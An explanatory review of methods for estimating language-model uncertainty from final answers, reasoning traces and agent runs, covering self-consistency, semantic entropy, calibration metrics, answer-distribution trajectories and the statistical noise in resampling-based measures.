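# Do the reasoning traces and action records of language models reveal uncertainty that their final answers hide?

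## What is claimed, and how final answers alone are analysed

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Because the draws are random, the same model can give ten different responses to the same question asked ten times. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Some systems, called agents, also act. For example, an agent might query a database, read the result, ask the customer a question, and then change a booking. An *agent run*, also called a rollout, is one complete attempt at such a task, including the ordered actions and the observations that the environment returns.

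People who rely on a language model need some idea of when its answers are wrong. The claim is that judging this from the final answer alone, or from several answers to the same question, ignores evidence in the model's reasoning trace and action record. For example, a model might try two methods, get two different totals, drop one without giving a reason, and then state "18" as flatly as it would after a clean calculation. A reader could see this warning sign in the trace but not in the answer.

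To test this, researchers turn the trace or the run into a *trajectory*, an ordered sequence of numerical points. Each point may be a probability, a *text embedding* (a vector from a separate encoder that places similar texts close together), or a *hidden state* (the vector of the model's own internal activations at a given layer and token). Which of these a tester can use depends on their access to the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of the field, separates black-box methods, which use only the outputs returned through an interface, from white-box methods, which also use token probabilities, hidden states, gradients or parameters. Another survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), adds a gray-box class for interfaces that return some signal beyond the text. The two-way split is enough for most purposes.

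### Uncertainty, error and instability

*Uncertainty* is the spread of probability over possible answers. *Error* is a wrong final answer. *Instability* is variation in the steps leading to an answer, either within one trace or across repeated runs. Papers use these terms interchangeably, which causes a good part of the disagreement about trajectories, so it helps to look at cases where only one of the three occurs.

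Uncertainty, error and unstable reasoning can each occur without the others. A model asked to call a fair coin toss might write every time that the coin is fair and either side will do, then answer heads in half the samples and tails in the other half. Its uncertainty is at its maximum, though its reasoning never varies and any given call may be right. A model that has absorbed a common misconception might repeat the same false fact and give the same wrong answer in every sample, so neither its reasoning nor its answer varies. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges many traces into one graph of steps, includes a question on which all traces agree on the answer, but some argue for it directly while others eliminate the alternatives. This variation is not a problem if the shared answer is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found similar variation in agents in *Towards a Science of AI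 Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models five times on each task, and the agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a varying order.

The claim is most interesting where a model is wrong and unstable but its final answers show no uncertainty. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five sampled solutions that all end in the same wrong answer, 20. When the same model ranks the five solutions repeatedly, one of them moves from first place to last. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it clearly shows what trajectory methods are meant to detect.

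A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two arithmetic slips that cancel out. The final answer matches the key, so this is not an error in the sense used here, although the same derivation would fail on a slightly different problem.

### Four measures that use only the answer

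A trajectory score has to beat what the answers already give. Four measures do most of the work in this literature.

**Answer probability** uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. *UQLM* (2025), a software package that collects these scores, offers the probability of the whole sequence, a length-normalised version (so that long answers do not score as less certain merely for being long) and the probability of the least likely token. The measure needs no extra model calls if the interface returns probabilities. It is flawed when a trace comes first, because the trace has often already stated the answer, which makes the answer tokens easy to predict. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that take images and text, the answer tokens had higher probability the more often the final answer appeared in the trace, so a high value there reflects commitment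 to the trace. A related measure, P(True), avoids part of this problem by asking the model whether its answer is true and taking the probability of the token "True".

**Self-consistency** samples $K$ traces, throws the reasoning away and uses the share that agree on the most common answer $\hat a$:

$$SC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a].$$

Suppose ten samples on a word problem give 18 seven times, 12 twice and 20 once. The answer chosen by vote is 18, with a confidence of 0.7.

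**Semantic entropy** uses the whole distribution of answers and not only the winner's share. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. Sample $n$ answers. Group the ones that mean the same, usually by checking with a language-inference model whether each of two answers entails the other, so that "Paris" and "the city is Paris" land in one group. Then compute the entropy over groups,

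$$SE = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log p(s).$$

With white-box access, $p(s)$ comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in group $s$ and dividing by the total. With black-box access it is simply the fraction of samples in the group. For the word problem the fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25+0.32+0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0 nats, and an even three-way split about 1.10. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed the method at what they call confabulations, which are outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary. They did not aim it at answers that are wrong in the same way every time.

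**Stated confidence** is a number that the model gives when asked how sure it is. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, average it over the samples that voted for the winning answer, and then try the plainest possible mixture,

$$SCVC = \tfrac12\,SC + \tfrac12\,VC,$$

where $VC$ is that average. If the seven samples that answered 18 claim 90% confidence on average, the mixture gives 0.8.

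Stated confidence varies widely in quality. In the tests of *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave 97.7% of its answers the highest possible confidence, which makes the number nearly useless for telling one answer from another. Stated confidence can be much more informative in a reasoning model, possibly because the model states it after writing the trace, with the whole trace in its context. The "answer-only" baseline may therefore already contain some information about the reasoning path, which rightly makes it harder to beat.

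### How to tell whether a confidence score is any good

The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The scores 0.9 and 0.7 are higher than both wrong answers' scores, while 0.4 is higher than 0.3 but lower than 0.6. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A tie usually counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

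AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, AUROC would still be 0.83, but a model with 60% accuracy would report an average confidence of 29%. *Calibration* is the separate property of confidence matching the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. The common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

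A fitted correction can repair calibration after the fact, but if it preserves the order of the confidence scores, it cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of four models had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, which a fitted correction cut to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC of that same confidence, which measures the separation, was only 0.53 to 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but that the ability to separate successes from failures on GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and file handling tasks, has not improved and has got worse in some of the newest models.

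In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when its confidence is high. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the five-answer example, a cut-off at 0.65 keeps two answers, both right. Lowering it to 0.5 adds the wrong answer at 0.6 and raises the risk to one in three. The risk is one in four at 0.35 and two in five with no cut-off. Someone who runs such a system cares about a particular part of the curve of risk against coverage, and two scores with equal AUROC can differ there.

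Del and colleagues applied AUROC to three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B) on 17 tasks. These are their averages, rescaled so that 1 is perfect:

| Measure | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
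| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mixture of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mixture of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the mixture beat eight samples with either component alone. This matters because many trajectory papers compare their methods only with self-consistency, the weaker component in this table. The ranking may not carry over to other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that self-consistency correlated with correctness slightly better than stated confidence and P(True) did, but the intervals were so wide that the order could easily be chance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings and found no overall winner, though methods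 that combine several signals did well under most conditions. Testers therefore have to find the best final-answer analysis for each model and task, and it will probably be a mixture.

### Where final answers go blind

One gap comes from small samples. With two samples, self-consistency can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie. Ten samples allow steps of 0.1, but chance still affects the result. If the true probability of the answer 18 is 0.7, its share in ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14. A model that would give its favourite answer 90% of the time returns ten identical answers in about 35% of batches, and the entropy calculated from those batches is zero.

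Entropy estimated from few samples is also too low on average, because rare answers go unseen. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) gives the approximate shortfall as $(m-1)/2N$ for $m$ possible answers and $N$ samples. With three answers and ten samples that is 0.1 nats, which would raise the worked example from 0.80 to 0.90. McCabe and colleagues use a correction from ecology, where the same problem arises in counting species. One of the ten answers (the 20) appeared only once, so the estimated coverage of the sample is $1-1/10=0.9$. Multiplying the observed fractions by 0.9 and giving extra weight to rare groups brings the example to about 1.00 nats. The same ten answers therefore give 0.80, 0.90 or 1.00 depending on the estimator. *SENECA* (2026) notes that samples of about ten are usual in practice. McCabe and colleagues also found that two estimates of how many distinct answers a model would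 give, neither of which uses entropy, flagged wrong responses as well as or better than most of the more complex methods.

More sampling closes that gap, but it doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated this case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's default answer, drew 15 more at random and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only varying errors. Across four models and two sets of short factual questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The design nearly guaranteed this drop, because the self-consistent errors were chosen for having no variation in meaning. The other measures also fell, which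 the design did not guarantee: answer probability dropped from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, and P(True) from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

Tan and colleagues found that as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose a little. If that continues, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Ding's audit also found many consistent errors on harder material. In the audit, 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the GPT-4.1 entries, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those entries.

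The 48% comes from GPT-4.1 runs whose prompts did not ask for written reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate at high agreement was 28% with a prompt that asked for it and 39% without one. The course also did not log exact model versions, although Ding's smaller rerun with a logged version reproduced the high agreement without any gain in accuracy. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models. The 48% should therefore not be assumed to hold for them, though there is no obvious reason the mechanism would stop applying.

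### Uncertainty over a whole run

If answers miss something, one response is to define uncertainty over everything that happened. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, do this for agents. Their trajectory begins with a task specification $E_0$ and a user's first request $O_0$. At each turn $i$ the agent takes an action $A_i$ and the environment returns an observation $O_i$. A state $E_i$ holds the log of the interaction together with the system's database, which the agent can inspect only through its tools. Writing $\mathcal F_{\le T}$ for the run up to turn $T$ and $U$ for entropy, they get

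$$U(\mathcal F_{\le T}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\,\big].$$

The uncertainty of a run is the uncertainty of the request, plus how unpredictable each action was given what came before it, plus how unpredictable each reply was. The state adds no term because a fixed rule updates it. This is the chain rule for entropy, and it splits the total over a long run into pieces that someone could try to estimate.

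Answer-only analysis is the special case with one question and one response. The formula then reduces to $U(O_0)+U(A_1\mid O_0)$, and most earlier work estimates only the second term, the uncertainty of the response given the question. For a written trace, the actions are the reasoning steps, and the last one is the answer. Several familiar scores use the step uncertainties in the sum, taking the highest, the average, or only the last.

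It follows that the joint uncertainty is never smaller than the answer's. This is a weak result, because part of the extra uncertainty may be harmless variation, such as whether a booking agent asks for the date before the destination. Oh and colleagues list this among their open problems. High uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent does not know what to do, or that several actions would work equally well, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the uncertainty value alone. They require a good estimator to give successful runs lower expected uncertainty than failed ones, but the definition does not guarantee this.

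Their pilot study suggests that this is still far off. It tested token probabilities, token entropy and stated confidence as predictors of success for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. The pilot averaged the uncertainty of the agent's own actions and left out the observation terms, so it tests only a rough approximation of the joint quantity and does not refute the formula. It does show that combining existing scores over a run is not enough to make them informative.

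### Three questions inside one claim

The same chain rule works in another order. For a trace $R$ that ends in answer $A$,

$$H(R,A) = H(A) + H(R\mid A).$$

Semantic entropy estimates the first term on the right. The second term is the variation in traces that remains once the answer is fixed. If ten samples all answer 18, five by one method and five by another, the first term is 0 and the second, counting methods and ignoring wording, is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. "The trace reveals uncertainty that the answer hides" could mean that the second term is above zero, that this variation carries information about the run, or that it helps to find mistakes, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

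The *information question* is whether the trajectory contains facts that cannot be recovered from the final answer. A single case is enough to show that it can, such as the two slips that cancel out, which appear in the trace but leave no mark on the answer. A more demanding version is whether the trajectory contains information about correctness. Evidence for that would be a signal that separates right from wrong among cases whose sampled answers look alike. Tan and colleagues report something close to this. Their small classifier, trained on hidden states, still scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when they tested it on the dataset it was trained for. But it used the hidden state at the last token of a short answer, not a trajectory, and it might have learned which sorts of question the model gets wrong. Detectors that only seem to read a trace have the same weakness.

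The *prediction question* is the practical one: does the trajectory predict errors better than the best final-answer analysis that uses similar compute? A good AUROC for the trajectory score alone does not answer this, because the score may repeat what the answers already show. The relevant quantity is the gain from adding one to the other. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) shows how misleading a standalone AUROC can be, though it tests the reverse case, adding stated confidence to a score based on the geometry of the trace. On medical questions with Gemini, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but raised the trace score's AUROC by only 0.002. On a broad exam benchmark with Claude, the gain was 0.112.

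Chaudhury and colleagues test whether adding a ranking score improves on answer entropy alone. The model judges pairs of its own solutions over several rounds, and the score measures how much the resulting ranking shifts between rounds. On 500 mathematics problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, entropy over five answers had an AUROC of 0.816, and adding the ranking score raised it to 0.843. They counted a question as unreliable if any of the five samples was wrong, so every question with disagreement counts as unreliable, unless the answers differ only in formatting. The small gain must then come from questions on which all five samples agreed, where answer entropy is zero and can't separate reliable questions from unreliable ones. The score also takes more computation, because each round needs four extra judgements for five solutions, and the answer-only baseline got no extra samples to match.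 Computation will be an issue for other methods too, especially those that resample the answer from many points inside a trace. On HotpotQA, where questions require looking up facts, the same kind of combination did worse than answer entropy for Claude.

The *instability question* asks whether the way of reaching an answer varies when the answers agree. The evidence has to hold the answer fixed. Shukla and colleagues propose a formula for this: take the $n$ traces that support the winning answer, measure a distance $d$ between 0 and 1 for every pair, and subtract the average from 1,

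$$D_R = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(R_i,R_j).$$

Three traces with pairwise distances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 have a stability of 0.6. This value depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Two sampled texts nearly always differ in wording, so a distance that is sensitive to paraphrase would make nearly any set of traces look unstable. Distance between text embeddings also has the opposite fault, because it can place two contradictory claims close together. Shukla and colleagues therefore align the claims of the two traces in order and check whether matching claims entail each other. They have published the design but no results yet. A convincing test would also need a baseline, such as the distance between a trace and a reworded copy of it.

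Instability that survives such a test does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong. Chaudhury and colleagues found that rankings which changed from round to round were associated with wrong answers. But on the reasoning tasks, the model was more often right when several solutions stayed in close competition within a single round.

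## Resampling the answer from points inside the reasoning

To resample a trace, a tester stops it partway, has the model continue from that point many times, and records the answers. The tester compares these answers, so they don't have to judge whether the argument changed or only the wording. If 14 of 16 continuations from one point give the answer 18, but only 6 of 16 do from a point two sentences later, those two sentences probably made 18 less likely.

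Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, develop this into a full set of measurements. They sample one trace per question, at temperature 0.7 (the setting that controls how random the draws are) and with a limit of 600 tokens. They then place checkpoints 16 tokens apart, including one before the first token and one after the last. The text up to a checkpoint is a *prefix*. From each prefix they draw 16 continuations with the same settings, and a parser reduces each continuation to an answer label, with a separate label for output that it cannot read. The estimated probability of an answer $a$ after $k$ tokens is the share of continuations that give it,

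$$\hat p_k(a)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbf 1[Y^{(i)}=a],$$

where $Y^{(i)}$ is the label of continuation $i$. The sequence of these distributions is the *answer-distribution trajectory*.

### Measuring the shape of a trajectory

*Effective support* is the exponential of the entropy at a checkpoint, $\exp(H(p_k))$. It can be read as the number of answers still in play: 1 if a single answer has all the probability, 2 if two answers share it equally. A *switch* is a change of leading answer between one checkpoint and the next. *Path length* adds up how far the distribution moves, using total variation distance:

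$$V=\sum_k \mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_{k+1}),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|.$$

When there are only two possible answers, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. *Directness* is the distance from the first distribution to the last, divided by the path length, so a trajectory that never doubles back scores 1. *Commitment time* is the earliest point, as a fraction of the trace, from which one answer's probability stays at 0.8 or higher until the end. It is undefined if there is no such point. Two other measures are the number of times the lead returns to an answer that held it earlier, and how evenly the movement is spread over the trace.

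Suppose that a question has two possible answers, 12 and 18, and that two traces have four checkpoints each:

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 12 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.61, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.61, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 |
| Mean effective support | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Switches | 1 | 0 |
| Path length | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Directness | 1 | 0.5 |
| Commitment time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

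Both traces end with a probability of 0.9 on 18. Their entropies match at every checkpoint because entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. Only Trace A's leading answer changes, from 12 to 18. Directness is easy to misread, since Trace A is perfectly direct despite this change. Trace B has a directness of 0.5, even though 18 leads throughout, because its probability shifts slightly towards 12 and back.

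Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also sort traces into eight mechanisms, according to when the right answer leads:

| Trace's answer | Mechanism | When the right answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stable success | Throughout |
| Right | Rescue | Not at the start, but at the end |
| Right | Detour success | At the start and the end, but not throughout |
| Right | Fragile success | Not at the end |
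| Wrong | Never discovered | Never |
| Wrong | Escape | At the start, but not at the end |
| Wrong | Failed rescue | Only somewhere in between |
| Wrong | Stochastic miss | At the end |

If 18 is the right answer, Trace A is a rescue and Trace B is a stable success. If 12 is right, Trace A is an escape and Trace B is a "never discovered" failure. Fragile successes and stochastic misses can occur because the model still samples its answer at random after completing its reasoning, so it sometimes gives an answer other than the most likely one. All eight labels require the answer key, so they can be used to describe an error afterwards but not to flag one in advance.

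### Results on sixteen models

The experiments cover sixteen open-weight models of 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, all much less capable than current models. They use four datasets: GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems). Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of the eight mechanisms. When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues paired traces from different models on the same question, pairs with similar entropy curves could still differ in which answer was leading.

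They also split the variation in each measure into parts due to the model, the dataset, the combination of the two, and differences among traces from the same model and dataset. The last part was the largest for every measure. Its share of the variance, calculated by squaring the reported components, is about 64% for commitment time, 60% for switches and 49% for path length. They take this as evidence that the measures capture real differences between individual traces. But they sampled only one trace per question, so this part also includes any differences in difficulty between questions. Separating the two would require several traces per question.

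Accuracy tended to be higher where models committed earlier. Among the 64 combinations of model and dataset, the most accurate quarter (79% right on average) committed about 0.5 standard deviations earlier than was typical for the dataset, and had narrower support and fewer switches. The quarter with the shortest traces committed about 0.75 standard deviations later than was typical and got 19% right. These are comparisons between averages, so they don't show that, for one model, the traces that commit early are more often right than the ones that commit late. A capable model on an easy dataset has most of its probability on the right answer from the start, so it will commit early nearly every time.

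Instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and responses) led to narrower support and earlier commitment, the same shift seen with higher accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 widened support and delayed commitment. Path lengths from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the sampling settings match.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether any of this improves error prediction. A test would need a strong baseline, because the method takes a lot of computation. A trace of 240 tokens has 16 checkpoints and so takes 256 continuations. Because late continuations are short, these take about as much computation as 128 full responses, which would make a very good sample for self-consistency. Reasoning models write much longer traces. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that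 Qwen3-8B averaged 16,604 tokens on the problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With a checkpoint every 16 tokens, one such trace would take more than 16,000 continuations.

### Why the average should not drift

The first checkpoint comes before any reasoning, so its 16 continuations are 16 fresh attempts at the question, the same sample that self-consistency uses. A trajectory therefore starts from the answer-only baseline, and the later checkpoints matter for what they add to it.

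They cannot add a shift in the average. Write $p_k(a)$ for the true probability that the model ends in answer $a$, given the question $Q$ and the first $k$ tokens $C_{1:k}$. The model draws the next token $c$ from its own distribution, so by the law of total probability

$$\mathbb E[p_{k+1}(a)\mid C_{1:k}]=\sum_c p(c\mid Q,C_{1:k})\,P(Y=a\mid Q,C_{1:k},c)=p_k(a).$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose the probability of the answer 12 starts at 0.7, and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. The probability changes within each trace, but its average across traces stays at 0.7. The average entropy can only fall or stay level, because entropy is a concave function. A decline in average uncertainty along the trace therefore follows from the definition, and a plot of it would look the same whether the reasoning was good or bad.

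The result requires the trace and its continuations to come from the same sampling procedure. It can fail for a greedy trace, which always takes the most probable token. It can also fail when there is a length limit. If every continuation gets a new limit of 600 tokens, a continuation from a late checkpoint has more room to finish than the original trace did, so answers that need a long derivation will appear to gain support.

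This also limits how many of the errors that sampled answers miss can be caught by resampling. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 95% of the time. Of the traces in which that answer's probability drops to one half or lower at some checkpoint, at least half must end in a different answer. Only 5% of all traces end in a different answer, so traces with such a drop can make up at most 10% of the total. If the model gives the answer 100% of the time, the trajectory is flat, because every continuation from every prefix the model could write gives the same answer. When that answer is wrong, it is one of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues isolated, and answer-distribution trajectories do not help detect it.

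The same limit applies to the instability question. If the model always answers 18, resampling gives 18 at every point in every trace, even when the traces use different methods. Resampling free continuations can show where in a trace doubt about the answer was resolved, but it shows very little when there was no doubt at the start.

### How much of the movement is noise

With 16 continuations per checkpoint, the estimates jump around even when nothing has changed. If the true probability of 12 is $p$ at two neighbouring checkpoints and each estimate uses $N$ continuations, the expected difference between the estimates is about

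$$\mathbb E\,|\hat p_{k+1}-\hat p_k|\approx\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi N}}.$$

For an even split and $N=16$, this comes to 0.14. Path length adds up absolute differences, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Over the 15 transitions of a 240-token trace, a model that stayed at 50:50 throughout would get a path length of about 2.1, more than three times that of Trace A, where the leading answer actually changed. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues divide by the number of transitions when they compare traces, which puts long and short traces on the same scale but does not remove the noise.

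Switches are less reliable. A switch is counted when the set of leading answers changes, and a tie for first place counts as a separate set. Two batches of 16 samples drawn from a true 50:50 split therefore register a switch about 64% of the time. Commitment time is also sensitive to sampling noise, because a single estimate below the 0.8 threshold resets it. When a model has settled on an answer with probability 0.9, about 7% of batches still give an estimate below the threshold, and the chance of at least one such estimate over ten checkpoints is about one half.

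The noise also depends on the answer distribution. It is largest for an even split, falls to about 0.08 at 90:10, and disappears when every continuation agrees. Path length and the number of switches will therefore rise with entropy even if no trace ever changes course, and more accurate models could switch less partly because their answers are spread over fewer options. A tester who found that path length predicts errors would have to show that it adds information beyond the first 16 answers, which take less computation to sample. One check is to draw a second batch from each prefix. Any distance between two batches from the same prefix is noise, so only movement larger than that is evidence that the trace changed course.

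### The potential and stability of a trace

More samples reduce the problem. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw 128 continuations per prefix, which brings the expected difference at 50:50 down to 0.05. They follow one curve, the probability that a continuation reaches the right answer $y^*$, which they call the *potential*:

$$\mathrm{pot}(c_{<t};x)=P(y=y^*\mid c_{<t},x).$$

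Here $x$ is the question and $c_{<t}$ is the trace before token $t$. Each response can have at most 32,000 tokens, including the prefix, so continuing from a later point does not allow a longer response.

They prove that the average potential never falls along traces that end in the right answer, and describe this as evidence accumulating. This is consistent with the martingale property because the average includes only traces selected for their final answer, not all traces. In the earlier example, the probability of 12 starts at 0.7 and moves to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. Traces that end in 12 are more likely to have passed through 0.9, so their average rises to about 0.76. Among traces that end in 18, the average probability of 18 also rises, from 0.30 to about 0.43. The proof doesn't depend on $y^*$ being correct, so the average probability of any answer, right or wrong, never falls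 along the traces that end in it.

Individual curves can fall, and many do. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from six models and cut each correct response into 20 pieces. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the curves had no drop of more than ten percentage points. Noise could account for much of this. A flat curve at 50%, estimated from 128 samples at each of 20 points, would show at least one such drop about two-thirds of the time.

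The larger changes in potential are well outside the noise. Between 5% and 41% of the correct traces lost 30 points or more at some stage, usually because the model had tried an unproductive approach. In up to 20% of correct traces, the potential was still below 5% just before the end. Bachmann and colleagues connect these late jumps to guessing, where the model works through some plausible steps, makes no progress, and then gives the right number. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B answers 80 while writing that nothing in its reasoning supports it. This is good evidence on the information question, because the answer 80 looks the same whether or not the model derived it. However, finding such cases requires the answer key, as does sorting traces into the eight mechanisms.

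*Stability* removes that requirement. It replaces the right answer with the answer $y$ that the trace itself reached, and measures the share of continuations from each prefix that end in the same place:

$$\mathrm{stable}_N(c_{<t};x,y)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[y^{(n)}=y].$$

Someone could compute this score for a new question. Bachmann and colleagues found that it did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, since the models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early. Their published curves for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on two competition problems have similar shapes for right and wrong answers. Two problems are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the finding shows that early commitment does not always mean a correct answer. It is also compatible with the link that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found between accuracy and commitment, because better models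 can commit earlier on average even if wrong traces settle as early as right ones on a particular problem.

### Asking for an answer before the reasoning ends

A cheaper approach is to interrupt the trace and ask for an answer on the spot. Li and colleagues do this after each reasoning step in order to decide when the model can stop. Their method, TRACE, marks the start of a new step where the text contains a phrase that signals a change of direction. It then looks at the answers from the last $k=5$ steps and gives each candidate $a$ the score

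$$S(a)=\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{count}(a)}{k}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar c(a).$$

The first part is the share of recent steps that gave $a$. In the second part, $\bar c(a)$ is the average confidence at those steps, where confidence is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the answer's tokens. The model stops when the best score exceeds 0.8. Suppose $\alpha=0.7$ and the answer 18 has an average confidence of 0.9. If three of the last five answers were 18, its score is $0.42+0.27=0.69$ and the reasoning continues. If four were 18, its score is $0.56+0.27=0.83$ and the reasoning stops.

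These forced answers measure something different from $p_k$. Halfway through a long multiplication, a model may be almost certain to finish with 18, so that free continuations agree from the beginning, yet give a different guess at every step when forced to answer immediately. The martingale argument doesn't cover forced answers, so they can vary even when all the final answers agree. They might therefore provide evidence that free continuations cannot, but they are harder to interpret because the variation may only mean that the calculation was unfinished.

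The score works fairly well as a stopping rule. On five mathematics benchmarks, it reduced four models' token use by 21% to 30% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2 percentage points. The extra answers took up only 2% to 3% of the tokens used. Steps with a correct interim answer mostly scored between 0.8 and 1, while steps with an incorrect one were spread more widely. This evidence that the score can detect errors is weaker than it seems, because the comparison pools steps from different questions, and easy questions will tend to have interim answers that are both stable and right. Li and colleagues compare their score with single-step confidence and other stopping rules, but not with agreement among several complete responses. They also acknowledge that the agreement part of the score can be high when the answers are consistently wrong.

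### Locating the token where the answer changes

Checkpoints spaced 16 tokens apart show roughly where the answer distribution moved. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the exact token where it shifts. They took one greedy response from GPT-3.5 and, at every position, listed the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They drew 30 continuations from each alternative and weighted the resulting answers by probability. To tell real shifts from noise, which simple counts of switches don't do, they fitted a statistical model that compares the possibility of no abrupt change in the series with that of at least one.

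On one question about an actress, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer for the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the response falsely named Mia Sara as the American actress born on a certain date, and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara. Abrupt changes like this appeared in 63% of the responses on joining the last letters of names, 27% on GSM8K and none on tracking coin flips, with 30 questions per task. Analysing each response took about a million tokens.

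Bigelow and colleagues point out that the model's confidence on the actress question was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. This gap is another reason not to rely on answer probability when a trace comes first. It is a much weaker argument against sampling several answers, because fresh samples would have shown approximately the same 40%. Unlike sampling answers alone, finding the fork traces the uncertainty to one fact, which a person could then look up.

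Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know whether the model's internal activations already contain the distribution that resampling estimates. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.2 3B. The first experiment added a vector to the activations to push a response towards a chosen answer. The vector was the average difference between 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that did not. In a word problem where the right answer was a 3% profit, the push often worked until the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114, and almost never afterwards. Across positions in that response, success correlated at 0.57 with the chosen answer's probability at each position. The experiment covered only four questions, and neighbouring positions in one response are far from independent.

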